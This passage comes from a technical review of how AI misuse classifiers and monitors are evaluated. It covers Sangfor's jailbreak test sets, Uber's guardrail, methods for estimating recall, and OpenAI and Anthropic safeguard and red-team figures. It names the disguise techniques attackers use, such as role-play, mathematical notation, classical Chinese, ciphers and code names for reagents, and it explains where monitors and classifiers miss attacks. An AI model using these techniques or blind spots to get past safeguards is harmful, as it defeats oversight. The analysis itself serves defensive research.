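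Other Moltbook collections have different labels. *When Agents Talk* (2026) covers 228,684 posts from more than 39,500 accounts over 17 days. The researchers used a language model to help classify harmful content and reviewed high-risk samples themselves. *Moltbook Dataset with Annotations* has 44,376 posts that GPT-5.2 sorted into nine subjects and five levels of toxicity. These labels don't identify prompt injection, and a classifier's score on them would measure how far it agrees with GPT-5.2. The publishers removed the posters' names to protect privacy, so researchers can't keep each account's posts together when they split the data into training and test sets.

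There seem to be few or no published tests of misuse classifiers on any of these collections. Keane's corrected collection could be used for one if people labelled the roughly 3,000 items that still match a keyword and read a random sample of the other 204,000 or so, where any attacks without a keyword would be.

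## Sangfor and Uber: classifiers in commercial production

Companies that run a misuse classifier have access to the attacks in their customers' traffic, the harmless traffic around them, and the classifier that screened both. Outside researchers usually lack these. In August 2026 Sangfor, a security company in Shenzhen, released nine test sets, six of them drawn mostly from customer traffic. Its classifier averaged an F1 of 58 on those six and 85 on public benchmarks. This gap is weak evidence that real attacks are harder to catch, because Sangfor picked threats that had already got past the classifier. Uber also tunes a classifier on live traffic, but its published benchmark contains none of that traffic.

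### Six threats from customer traffic

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* follows a classifier that Sangfor put into service on 30 March 2026. It was trained on about 200,000 Chinese and English records, mostly made by the company's security staff. From April to June, Sangfor had to update it for 15 new threats, and the researchers built test sets for six of them.

Three of the six disguise familiar requests as role-play, systems of equations, or classical Chinese full of historical allusions. The other three are kinds of content that Sangfor had not trained the classifier to recognise. The dangerous safety advice includes a tip to switch on an extractor fan during a gas leak. One gambling item is a question about which staking system for a dice game is more scientific. One territorial item is a question about hot pot in Chongqing, worded as if the city belonged to South Korea.

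The table gives F1 for the first version of Sangfor's classifier, Qwen3Guard-8B, and Sangfor's classifier after six updates. The "flag everything" column gives the F1 of a classifier that flags every item, 2H/(2H + B) for H harmful and B harmless items.

| Test set | Harmful | Harmless | Sangfor, 30 March | Qwen3Guard-8B | Flag everything | Sangfor, six updates later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
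| Classical Chinese | 1,039 | 898 | 72.7 | 93.4 | 69.8 | 96.2 |
| Territorial claims | 2,034 | 1,795 | 21.6 | 21.2 | 69.4 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 128 | 56 | 61.0 | 55.4 | 82.1 | 99.2 |
| Gambling | 357 | 399 | 52.4 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 1,260 | 643 | 84.1 | 86.3 | 79.7 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical notation | 413 | 497 | 58.0 | 77.6 | 62.4 | 97.0 |
| Average of the six | | | 58.3 | 66.2 | 71.3 | 97.9 |
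| Average of six public benchmarks | | | 85.3 | 85.6 | | 86.8 |

Flagging everything would be useless in service, yet it scores higher than the averages of both Sangfor's first version and Qwen3Guard. More than half of the items are harmful, which favours flagging everything, and many of the harmless ones are easy to mistake for attacks. The public benchmarks have their own proportions of harmful items, which alone could explain part of the 27-point gap. The score of 85 may also be inflated, because Sangfor's training data included samples from public sources such as ToxicChat and HarmBench, which resemble the six benchmarks but are not among them.

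### Testing a classifier on its own failures

Suppose two classifiers each catch 90% of attacks, and their misses are unrelated. On a test set made up of the first classifier's misses, the first would have a recall of zero and the second a recall of 90%, although they are equally good. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, points out that anyone can build a test on which a model scores zero, as long as the model makes some errors.

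Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this bias on four standard language tests in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used each of 18 models in turn to remove the easy questions, then scored all the models on the rest. On one test, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but none exceeded 45% on the questions left by the strongest filter. A model usually fell several places in the ranking when it had done the filtering itself, and never rose. Human labellers had also disagreed more often on the remaining questions. A collection of a classifier's errors may likewise contain many items with disputable labels.

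This bias can also affect related models. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) studied benchmarks that keep only the questions most models in a panel fail. On a coding benchmark, a panel member's disadvantage persisted when it answered in a different prompt format. When one line of models made up half the panel, other models from that line also did slightly worse. Sangfor's classifier and Qwen3Guard both derive from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, so Qwen3Guard's scores may have a little of the same bias.

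It is unclear how much of Sangfor's test sets consists of the classifier's own failures. The researchers describe the harmful items as ones the classifier let through, and the harmless items as ones it wrongly flagged, plus some that staff wrote to test the same boundary. But the 30 March version caught 1,227 of the 1,260 harmful role-play items (97.4%), so the description can't be literally true of that version. It also wrongly flagged 430 of the 643 harmless role-play items (66.9%). On gambling, its recall was lower, at 42.6%, and so was its false positive rate, at 17.8%.

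The harmful role-play items might instead have got past a later version, because role-play was the fifth threat and Sangfor had updated the classifier four times by then. But that version's F1 on the set was 87.3, and F1 puts a floor under recall:

R ≥ F1 / (2 − F1).

For a given F1, recall is lowest when there are no false alarms, so an F1 of 0.873 means a recall of at least 77%. Most of the harmful items therefore cannot be ones that version missed either. Perhaps the researchers found each threat through a few failures and then collected everything similar, whether or not the classifier had caught it.

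An experiment in the paper's appendix helps to separate the choice of items from the choice of threats. The researchers trained three other base models on the same initial data. None had screened the customers' traffic, so their individual errors could not have shaped the test sets. They averaged 55, 56 and 62 on the six threats, close to the deployed version's 58. Only on classical Chinese did the deployed version do much worse, with 73 against 88 to 90, which is the pattern that selecting its failures would produce. (The other models were also somewhat larger.)

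The low average therefore has little to do with quirks of the deployed model. It probably reflects gaps in training data that all four models shared. Sangfor chose these six threats because they exposed such gaps, so the average is lower than it would have been for threats the classifier already handled. Nobody knows what share of all real attacks the six represent.

### A policy the other classifiers were not given

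The territorial set has the lowest scores and the most items. Sangfor's harm policy follows the content rules of the place where the classifier operates, and it treats violations of territorial sovereignty as a danger to national security. Few companies elsewhere would ask a classifier to block a silly question about hot pot. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.9 on this set and the larger ShieldGemma 0.1, as expected, since neither has a rule about territorial sovereignty.

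Chinese developers' classifiers did little better. The policy in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* covers deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events and public figures, but does not mention territory. Qwen3Guard-8B's F1 of 21.2 implies that it caught between 12% and 22% of the harmful items. Sangfor's researchers evidently ran the model in strict mode, so a lenient setting is unlikely to explain the low score. On a moderation benchmark from OpenAI, they measured 68.3 for the model, close to the Qwen team's own figure of 68.8 in strict mode and well below its 81.3 in loose mode.

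The same classifier can look too strict under another policy. *TWGuard* (2026) examines 21 harmless prompts that Qwen3Guard flagged in a test for Taiwan, 18 of which concerned politics. One was a request to speak as Taiwan's president and give a neutral analysis of the war in Ukraine. The labellers considered this ordinary civic discussion.

*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a classifier whose operators can add or redefine harm categories while it is running. Its 8B version scored 10.6 on the territorial set, but Sangfor's researchers ran every classifier with its official prompt template, so it presumably never received the territorial rule. Rerunning it with a sentence describing the rule would show how much of the failure was due to the missing rule.

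Leaving out the territorial set raises Qwen3Guard-8B's average on the new threats from 66 to 75 and roughly halves the gap between that average and its score on the public benchmarks. It also narrows the gap for Sangfor's first version from 27 points to 20.

### Collected attacks beside reproduced ones

The other three test sets in the release contain attacks constructed in the lab using the same disguises. For classical Chinese and mathematical notation, the researchers applied published attack methods to harmful requests. For role-play, they took 529 attacks from DeepInception, an earlier method. These sets contain no harmless items, so false alarms are impossible and the formula above gives recall exactly.

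The collected attacks were often easier to catch. Sangfor's first version caught 97% of the collected role-play attacks but 70% of the DeepInception ones. Qwen3Guard-8B caught at least 88% of the collected attacks in classical Chinese and 44% of the reproduced ones. By the same calculation, seven of the eight ready-made classifiers in the study certainly caught a larger share of the collected classical Chinese attacks than of the reproduced ones. For role-play and mathematical notation, many of the F1 scores fit too wide a range of catch rates to tell which set was easier, but none of them shows a classifier doing worse on the collected attacks.

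Choosing items that had got past a classifier should have made the collected attacks harder, so that bias cannot explain the result. A likelier reason is that the method for classical Chinese searches for wording that defeats a model, while most customers' users probably make only a few attempts. The two kinds of set also differ in the requests inside the attacks and in language, since the role-play and mathematical attacks from the lab are all in English. Even so, these pairs hold the type of disguise roughly constant, which few comparisons of collected and lab-constructed attacks do, and they give no sign that attacks from real use are harder.

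### How Sangfor updates the classifier

Sangfor's system turns each confirmed threat into training data and a new version of the classifier:

1. **Trigger.** Security staff look for new jailbreak techniques in customer feedback, internal tests, research papers and forums. Customers also report harmful content that got through, as a bank might with gambling requests. To find content nobody has reported, the system measures how far each conversation is in meaning from its ten nearest training examples. It groups the most unusual conversations and sends any group of at least 30 to staff, who decide whether it is a threat. They then write a description and attach at least 30 examples.
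2. **Generation.** Language models produce about 4,000 training items, half of them harmless. For a new disguise, they derive rewriting rules from the examples and apply them to plain requests from a pool of more than 100,000. For a new kind of content, they imitate the examples and write harmless items on the same subject, so that the classifier can't succeed by recognising the subject.
3. **Checking.** A model checks each label against the staff's description of the threat. For a new disguise, it also checks that the items cover all ten of Sangfor's harm categories.
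4. **Rebalancing.** The deployed classifier labels every item eight times. An item counts as hard if the classifier is ever wrong or its average confidence is 80% or less. The system keeps all the hard items and some of the easy ones.
5. **Retraining.** The system trains a new version from the base model on the data kept from every round so far. Starting afresh makes it easy to discard a bad round.
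6. **Release test.** The new version goes into service if its F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Below 90, the system generates new data. In between, or after a larger fall on an earlier threat, it adds a stage of reinforcement learning that penalises misses more than false alarms. After a second failure, staff take over.

The rebalancing step corrects for the direction of the classifier's errors. The first version flagged too much role-play, so most of the hard items were harmless. Based on the paper's totals, there were about 1,100 hard harmless items and 570 hard harmful ones. Training on these alone would push the classifier too far towards passing role-play, so the system also adds easy items. On the side that the classifier handles well, in this case the harmful items, it adds half as many easy items as there are hard ones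 (285). On the harmless side it adds a quarter as many (276).

In tests on two of the threats, gambling and role-play, training on hard items alone gave F1 scores of 90.1 and 89.4, compared with 98.6 and 98.4 for the rebalanced data. Training on the whole batch gave similar scores to rebalancing, 97.3 and 98.5, so rebalancing mainly reduces the amount of training data needed, by about a third for gambling and over two fifths for role-play.

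The researchers seem to have used the published test sets for the release test as well. After the first training stage, the version for classical Chinese scored 92.7, short of the required 95. Reinforcement learning raised it to 96.7, the same figure that appears in the main results. The researchers gave more training to any version that did badly on a test set, so the release rule ensured that each version would score at least 95 on its own threat. The improvement from 58 to 98 is far too large to come from this alone, but the last few points may not carry over to new traffic.

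### Speed, and the threat that Sangfor could not close

A normal round takes about 16 hours: two for staff to confirm the threat and prepare the examples, five to generate data, three to check it and six to train. Reinforcement learning, which two of the six rounds needed, adds eight hours. Sangfor's staff used to take 40 to 90 hours per threat. The researchers say the new process takes about a fifth of the time, which is true if a 16-hour round is compared with the slowest manual ones, but a 24-hour round takes 60% as long as the fastest manual one. These times exclude how long a threat circulates before anyone notices it.

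Over two months the system closed 14 of the 15 threats, or about seven a month, up from the three or four a month that staff had managed before. A threat counts as closed when a new version passes the release test. The researchers don't report what share of later attacks each version caught after deployment.

The exception was an attack in a language with little training text. The system failed twice and handed it to staff. The models that generate the training data are weak in such languages, so the classifier had poor examples to learn from. The system also can't handle attacks spread over several messages.

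Having staff confirm each threat takes about two hours, but it makes the training data harder to poison than in the self-labelled retraining that Piet and colleagues tested.

### AdaptiveGuard on the same threats

For comparison, Sangfor's researchers ran *AdaptiveGuard*, which two Australian universities and the toll-road operator Transurban developed together. It retrains itself on prompts that look unfamiliar. To find them, it calculates the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the model's internal representation of a prompt is from the averages for safe and unsafe training prompts, adjusting for how much each feature normally varies. If the prompt is too far from both averages, the system treats it as a new kind of attack.

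In its developers' test, this method recognised 95.5% of 1,050 jailbreaks as unfamiliar. The developers made the jailbreaks by disguising unsafe prompts in ten known ways, including Base64, ciphers and translation into Zulu. The familiar prompts used in training were all under 100 characters long, to match the messages Transurban's customers send, so the method may have recognised many jailbreaks as unfamiliar by their length alone.

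AdaptiveGuard marked 20% to 60% of the generated training items as unfamiliar for four of Sangfor's six threats. It marked none for the other two, territorial claims and dangerous safety advice, where the items are ordinary sentences and only their content is new. It never adapted to those two threats and scored 18.8 and 70.1 on them. It scored between 86 and 95 on the other four, but the researchers had trained it on Sangfor's entire batch instead of only the items it had marked. AdaptiveGuard had detected lab-constructed disguises at a high rate, but it did not match that rate on Sangfor's threats, even though Sangfor's items in this test were also machine-written.

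### How long the released sets will stay useful

Sangfor's test sets are among the few that let outsiders score a classifier on attacks from a commercial service. Anyone can download them, so developers may train later classifiers on them, as some have done with ToxicChat. The latest version of Sangfor's classifier already averages 98, which leaves little room to measure progress. It made only two errors on the 184 items about dangerous safety advice.

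Attackers will also change their techniques. Sangfor built its system because new techniques appear within days, and by that reasoning attacks from the spring of 2026 will soon be a poor sample of current ones. The sets will still be useful for checking that an updated classifier catches old threats, which is one of the ways Sangfor's release test uses them.

### Uber's Persona Guardrail

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, October 2026) describes the classifier that Uber uses to protect its customer-facing AI agents. The classifier checks whether a message fits the agent's job, so a ride-booking agent can refuse a harmless request for medical advice. Each agent has written lists of permitted and forbidden kinds of request. A language model takes the relevant list and each message as input and outputs "allow" or "block".

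A model drafts the first list of permitted requests from the agent's code and product documents. The classifier then runs in shadow mode, labeling customers' messages but blocking nothing. Uber uses this live traffic to add legitimate requests that the draft left out, and runs each later revision in shadow mode before it takes effect.

PAGE, the benchmark that Uber published, contains none of this traffic. Its four agents handle office work, Slack, banking and travel, and come from AgentDojo, the research benchmark that Liu also used. The table shows where PAGE's 2,180 messages came from.

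| Source | Messages |
|---|---|
| Tasks and attack goals from AgentDojo, some adapted | 234 |
| Text written by Claude Opus 4.8 | 972 |
| Templates with interchangeable names, addresses and amounts | 582 |
| Requests valid for one agent but addressed to another | 288 |
| Harmful requests from AgentHarm, another research benchmark | 104 |

Most of the attacks came from templates because Claude refused to write them. Excluding AgentHarm, about 17% of the messages are exact duplicates of another message.

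PAGE is more informative about the effect of policy than about real attacks. Pal and colleagues gave one model the same 2,000 messages with different instructions. The model allowed 25.0% of the messages it should have blocked when it had only a general description of the agent, 9.9% when it had a list of permitted requests, and 4.7% after one revision of the list. False alarms stayed between 3.6% and 3.7%. Most of the gain came from harmless requests outside the agent's job, where detection rose from 57.3% to 93.5%, while detection of outright attacks rose only from 92.6% to 97.0%.

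Uber used the same lists to label the messages, so a model given those lists was bound to agree with the labels more often. This supports the suspicion that Sangfor's rivals would have done better if they had been given Sangfor's policy. Pal and colleagues revised the list after studying errors on these messages, but when they repeated the exercise with separate sets of messages for revision and testing, accuracy still rose from 91.9% to 96.1%.

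### What Uber reports from production

Pal and colleagues report that, in production, the classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of messages and wrongly allows fewer than 2%. They give no sample sizes, dates or separate figures for each agent.

A rise in the block rate may mean more attacks or more false alarms, and a disagreement between two versions of the classifier doesn't show which one is wrong. Uber therefore has a stronger model judge unlabelled production messages without seeing the classifier's decision. Reviewers then settle the disagreements and check a sample of the agreements, which is the only step in this process that can reveal attacks both models allowed. When Uber splits messages into one set for revising a list and another for testing it, it keeps near-copies and attacks from the same campaign in the same set.

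The 2% figure is hard to interpret because Pal and colleagues don't state its denominator. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 messages should be blocked and the classifier allows 100 of them. It has missed half of the messages it should have blocked, but those misses are only 1% of all messages. On PAGE, Pal and colleagues divide by the number of messages that should be blocked. If they did the same in production, recall there is above 98%.

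An earlier test, which Uber ran to choose a model, gave a less favourable figure. Uber tried several models on one of its agents, using harmless production requests and a set of attacks. The model it chose approved 99% to 100% of the harmless requests but also 15% of the attacks. A larger model approved only 7% of the attacks, but it was too slow and blocked up to 4% of the harmless requests. Uber has refined its lists since the first drafts, and customers' attacks may be easier to catch than the ones in that test. Working out how much each of these contributes to the difference between 15% and 2% would require a random sample of labelled traffic, with its size and number of attacks reported.

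## Estimating what a classifier misses in live traffic

Operators need a random sample because staff normally read only the conversations a classifier flags. Their reviews show what share of the flags were right, which is the classifier's precision. Recall also depends on the attacks the classifier missed, and nobody has read those conversations. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. If only patients who test positive have a biopsy, the records will contain almost no cases that the test missed.

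User complaints, like incident reports, can't reliably show how many attacks a classifier misses, because recall measured only on attacks that come to light can be far higher than recall on all attacks. A fall in the number of flags is also ambiguous, since it could mean that there are fewer attacks or that attackers have found a new disguise that gets past the classifier.

### Reading a sample of unflagged conversations

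The remedy is to read some of the conversations that the classifier passed. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) covers the same problem in document search. It takes separate random samples from the items that a search retrieved and the items it left behind, then estimates how many relevant ones each group contains. For a misuse classifier, let A be the number of attacks among the flagged conversations and N₀ the number of unflagged conversations. If staff read n₀ of the unflagged ones and find x attacks,

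recall ≈ A / (A + N₀ · x/n₀).

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 conversations. The classifier flags 10,000, and reviewers estimate that 6,000 of those are attacks. Staff then read a random 2,000 of the 990,000 unflagged conversations and find two attacks. That 0.1% rate implies 990 misses in total and recall of 6,000/6,990, or about 86%.

This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only two attacks, and another sample of 2,000 might easily have contained none or five. The 95% confidence interval for the true average is 0.24 to 7.2 attacks per 2,000 conversations. That corresponds to between 120 and 3,570 misses, or a recall of about 63% to 98%.

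The estimator is also biased slightly upward, because underestimating the number of misses raises recall more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers recall. If the true number of misses were 990, the estimates would average 86.7% over many samples, compared with a true recall of 85.8%. This bias is trivial compared with the width of the interval. A more serious problem is that about one sample in seven would contain no attacks, and a careless team would then report recall of 100%.

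If staff read 2,000 unflagged conversations and found no attacks, the 95% upper limit on the attack rate would be 3/2,000, or 0.15%. That allows for 1,485 misses, so the team could claim only that recall is at least 80%. Staff would have to read about 9,400 unflagged conversations without finding an attack to show recall of at least 95%, and about 49,000 to show 99%. A classifier with recall of exactly 95% would fail the 9,400-conversation test 19 times out of 20, because the sample would contain three of its misses on average.

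Staff need to read far fewer of the flagged conversations. If they read 500 and found 300 attacks, the estimate of 6,000 attacks would have a margin of error of about 430, which would change recall by only about one percentage point.

Reviewers' mistakes matter more among the unflagged conversations because attacks are rare there. A reviewer who wrongly marks one harmless conversation in 1,000 as an attack would add two false attacks to the two real ones, and the estimate of recall would fall from 86% to 75%. A second reader can correct this quickly by checking the few conversations marked as attacks. Overlooked attacks are harder to catch, because someone would have to reread the whole sample. Reviewers are also likely to overlook some of the same attacks as the classifier, such as an exchange about reagents in which every chemical has the name of a food flavouring.

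### Sampling by the classifier's score

Reading 1,000 conversations to find each attack is slow, but using the classifier's scores to choose which conversations to read can make the search more efficient. Attacks are usually more common among conversations that scored just below the threshold than among those that scored near zero. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), which proposes ways for online platforms to measure accuracy under that EU law, recommends stratified sampling. The platform sorts unflagged items into bands by score, has people label a random sample from each band, and combines the results, weighting each band by its size. A poor classifier makes this method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimated number of misses, because people decide which sampled items are misses.

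Suppose the 990 misses in the example fall into two bands:

| Score | Conversations | Attack rate | Attacks | Conversations to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 40,000 | 2% | 800 | 588 |
| Low | 950,000 | 0.02% | 190 | 1,412 |

For the most precise estimate, the last column divides the 2,000 readings among the bands in proportion to N√(p(1 − p)), where N is the number of conversations in a band and p is its attack rate. Nobody knows p in advance, so an operator has to approximate this division. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) proposes two practical ways to do so, using only the classifier's outputs to form the bands.

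In this example, the standard error on the number of misses falls from about 700 to 430. A simple random sample would need about 5,400 conversations to be as precise.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low band. The 1,412 conversations from that band would contain an average of 0.3 attacks, so staff would usually find none, even if the band as a whole contained about 2,000 misses. The method therefore measures near misses well but gives a poor estimate of confident misses. Confident misses may be more serious, because an adaptive attacker will look for wording that scores as low as possible.

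If an operator skips the low band because reading it turns up so few attacks, the recall estimate becomes biased. It then measures the classifier's recall only on attacks that scored above that band.

### Using a second detector

Another way to find misses is to run a different detector on the same traffic. If the two detectors make independent errors, the first should catch the same share of the attacks found by the second as it does of all attacks, so that share estimates its recall. For example, if the second detector finds 3,500 confirmed attacks and the first flagged 3,000 of those, the first detector's estimated recall is 86%. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch.

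The method goes wrong when some attacks are easier than others for both detectors. Suppose half of all attacks are plain and half are disguised, and each detector catches 90% of the plain ones and 10% of the disguised ones.

| Kind of attack | Attacks | Caught by each detector | Caught by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5,000 | 4,500 | 4,050 |
| Disguised | 5,000 | 500 | 50 |
| Total | 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,100 |

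Each detector's true recall is 50%, but the first caught 4,100 of the 5,000 attacks that the second found, so its estimated recall is 82%. This estimate is far too high even though the detectors' errors are independent within each kind of attack.

Real detectors often share training data and base models, which makes them more likely to miss the same attacks. Two detectors that work in different ways should give a better estimate. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe, which reads the guarded model's activations, with separate classifiers that read the text. On jailbreak attempts by red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it), the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. However, the probe was trained on labels from another Anthropic classifier, so it may miss some of the same attacks as that classifier.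 The researchers used this finding to build a stronger combined system, not to estimate recall.

It is safer to use the second detector only to decide which conversations to read. Staff can read many of the conversations that only the second detector flagged and a random sample of those that neither flagged. This no longer requires the two detectors to be independent. Uber's reviewers do something similar with its classifier and a stronger model. Sampling the conversations that neither detector flagged has the same weakness as sampling the low-scoring band, because the pool is huge and contains few attacks.

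### How OpenAI built its moderation tool from production data

OpenAI developed its moderation tool, which Lin and colleagues later tested on ToxicChat, in a project that used production traffic for both training and testing. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that only 0.04% of the sampled user prompts involved self-harm, and 0.017% contained hateful threats. At those rates, collecting examples by reading random prompts is very slow.

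They therefore chose most of their training data by score. In each of three rounds, they scored 500,000 production texts and picked about 2,000 for labelling. They picked some at random, some that scored above a threshold, and some that scored close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. About 40% of the texts picked this way broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of texts picked only at random. For hateful threats, the rates were 0.67% and 0.03%. If those percentages cover all three rounds, they found about 40 such threats with the mixed method and about two with random selection.

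This works well for training, but recall on these texts would not measure recall on live traffic because, except for the random portion, the selection leaves out every text that the classifier scored as harmless with high confidence.

An audit of the human labellers, rather than the classifier, had the same gap. For each category, auditors examined ten texts that labellers had marked as harmful and ten that the classifier had scored above 50%. The first ten could reveal harmless texts that the labellers had wrongly marked, and the other ten gave an estimate of the labellers' recall. The audit did not cover harmful texts that both the labellers and the classifier had passed.

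To test the classifier itself, Markov and colleagues used about 5,500 production texts. Their measure was AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Training data | Sexual content | Hate | Violence | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data (90,000 texts) | 0.698 | 0.417 | 0.490 | 0.063 |
| Plus 69,000 synthetic texts | 0.726 | 0.551 | 0.532 | 0.086 |
| Plus 60,000 production texts | 0.943 | 0.843 | 0.640 | 0.621 |

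Adding production data helped in every category, most of all self-harm. The synthetic texts are a weak comparison for self-harm, because the researchers wrote them mainly to correct errors on hateful content. Markov and colleagues attribute the poor performance of classifiers trained on public data to general differences between public and production texts. Production texts were usually much longer, for instance, and often contained worked examples for the model to imitate. The improvement from production data doesn't show that people with bad intentions write in ways that public data fails to capture.

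The absolute scores are hard to interpret because the test set was probably enriched with harmful texts. A random selection of 5,500 texts would contain only one or two hateful threats, too few for a meaningful score, yet the reported AUPRC for that category is 0.851. If the set was enriched, AUPRC would be lower on live traffic, where harmful texts are rarer. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI withheld the production texts for privacy and legal reasons and instead published a comparison with Perspective on public data.

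### What OpenAI's recent figures measure

OpenAI publishes a system card, or safety report, with each major model. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes several figures based on real conversations, but most of them measure the model's answers rather than the classifiers around it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports figures that OpenAI released in November 2026 for a new classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse.

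| Figure | Material | What it measures | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.822 on harassment | Difficult production conversations | Share of answers within policy | Model alone |
| 0.056% of turns | Typical production conversations, answered again by GPT-5.5 | Estimated rate of harassment violations | Model alone |
| 97.6% | 21 transcripts of AI agents at work inside OpenAI | Recall | Monitor for misbehaving agents |
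| 48% fewer flags | Images that users uploaded | Flag rate, relative to the old tool | Image classifier |

The harassment score of 0.822 comes from the Production Benchmarks, which OpenAI introduced once its models were passing an older set of tests almost perfectly. OpenAI built them around conversations that earlier models had handled badly, so they have the same bias as other test sets made from known failures, and the company warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Labels are a problem here too. GPT-5.5 seemed to do worse than its predecessor on hateful content, but OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows.

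According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), these tests and the jailbreak tests in the same report run without system-level safeguards. A better score therefore shows that the model gives safer answers, but not whether a classifier would have caught the unsafe ones.

An outside test of the newer GPT-6.2 Astra separated the classifiers' effect from the model's own refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes asking versions of the model for help with evading biological screening. An early version rarely refused with the system-level classifiers turned off. Versions with full production safeguards refused every time, so the classifiers probably accounted for nearly all of the refusals. This is close to a measurement of the classifiers' recall, though on requests from a lab benchmark. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated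 version that refused every request even without classifiers, so the same test can no longer measure what the classifiers add. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it also adjusted the refusal boundaries of both GPT-6.2 models after their resistance to jailbreaks had declined.

The estimate of 0.056% comes closer to describing live traffic. OpenAI took conversations with GPT-5.4, removed identifying details, had GPT-5.5 write a new final answer to each, and labelled the answers automatically. Calculating recall requires an estimate of how often violations occur. If 560 answers per million broke the harassment policy and a classifier caught 400 of them, its recall would be 71%. OpenAI gives no matching figure for its classifiers.

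Errors in the automatic labels would also limit such a calculation. If the labeller wrongly marked one harmless answer in 2,000, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, almost the entire estimate. The labeller could also miss the same violations as the classifier under test, which would make recall look too high. OpenAI calls the method experimental and reports that even when GPT-5.4 regenerated its own answers, their violation rates differed from those of the originals, sometimes by a lot. OpenAI also suspects that removing personal details led the labeller to mark some answers as containing invented facts when they did not.

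The only recall figure in the table is for a monitor that checks OpenAI's own AI agents for misbehaviour. It is not a misuse classifier, but its misses can also go unseen. OpenAI ran it ten times on each of 21 real transcripts that people had labelled as severity 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. It rated them at least that severe 97.6% of the time. On 63 borderline cases, it did so 69% of the time. Despite the repeated runs, the recall figure is based on only 21 transcripts. OpenAI also doesn't explain how it found them, and if an earlier version of the monitor had flagged them, the figure would be too high.

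OpenAI then tried to simulate unanticipated misbehaviour by removing the description of one kind of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions and checking whether the monitor still caught examples of it. Without the description, the monitor rated 95% of severity 3 examples as at least severity 2, but fewer than half as severity 3. Staff mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4, so they would probably have missed most of these examples. A developer of misuse classifiers could run the same test by leaving out one kind of attack at a time, although a new kind of attack may differ more from the known kinds than they do from one another.

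To catch cyberattacks, GPT-5.5 uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations about cybersecurity and a slower one to decide which answers to block. The UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every harmful cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration error prevented the institute from verifying the final version. In separate tests, the final version blocked every serious jailbreak that other outside red-teamers had found and OpenAI had verified. Its recall was 100% only on attacks OpenAI already knew about, and OpenAI had used these tests to improve the safeguards.

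The new image classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the old tool while finding about as many abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, 200 of them abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 200. Precision would rise from 20% to about 38%, and reviewers would have much less work. But the comparison only shows that the two tools have similar recall, so if the old one missed half of all abusive images, the new one would miss about half too.

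Companies that tried the classifier reported other measures. Newsroom America reports that reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, which is precision at a high threshold. SafetyKit found that recall was 90% for cases involving drawings or animations, but the report doesn't describe how SafetyKit collected the cases. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) welcomed the release in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* because developers of such classifiers have rarely published details of how they evaluate them.

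### Anthropic's flag rates and red-team results

Anthropic's figures score its classifiers more directly, but its figures for live traffic are flag rates. Cunningham and colleagues measured their final system's rate of 0.05% by running it in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, without letting it block anything. They compare it with three earlier designs:

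| System | Serious vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last column gives the classifiers' flag rates, not their false positive rates. Anthropic describes the 0.38% from its 2025 system as an increase in refusals of harmless queries, but that figure also came from ordinary traffic. In an earlier summary, Anthropic said the increase was not statistically significant.

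The fall in refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% also overstates how much the design improved. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design and set its threshold on WildChat, it refused 0.073% of production queries. Much of the gap between 0.38% and 0.073% may therefore come from the threshold or from newer training. Two of the intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final system, whose main advantages are its much lower use of compute and its red-team result.

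That red-team score is the number of serious vulnerabilities found per query. A serious vulnerability is a method that gets the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The score measures how hard the guarded model is to break, so it isn't recall either, since recall is the share of attacks the classifiers flag. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the classifiers account for most of the difference between systems, even though the guarded models also varied.

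Testers found only one vulnerability in the final system after about 1,700 hours of attempts. If that system were as vulnerable as the oldest design, a result this good would still have about a 15% chance of occurring. The rate also comes from a bounty programme and excludes vulnerabilities found elsewhere. Nobody in that programme found a jailbreak that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions in detail, but expert red-teamers working separately did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

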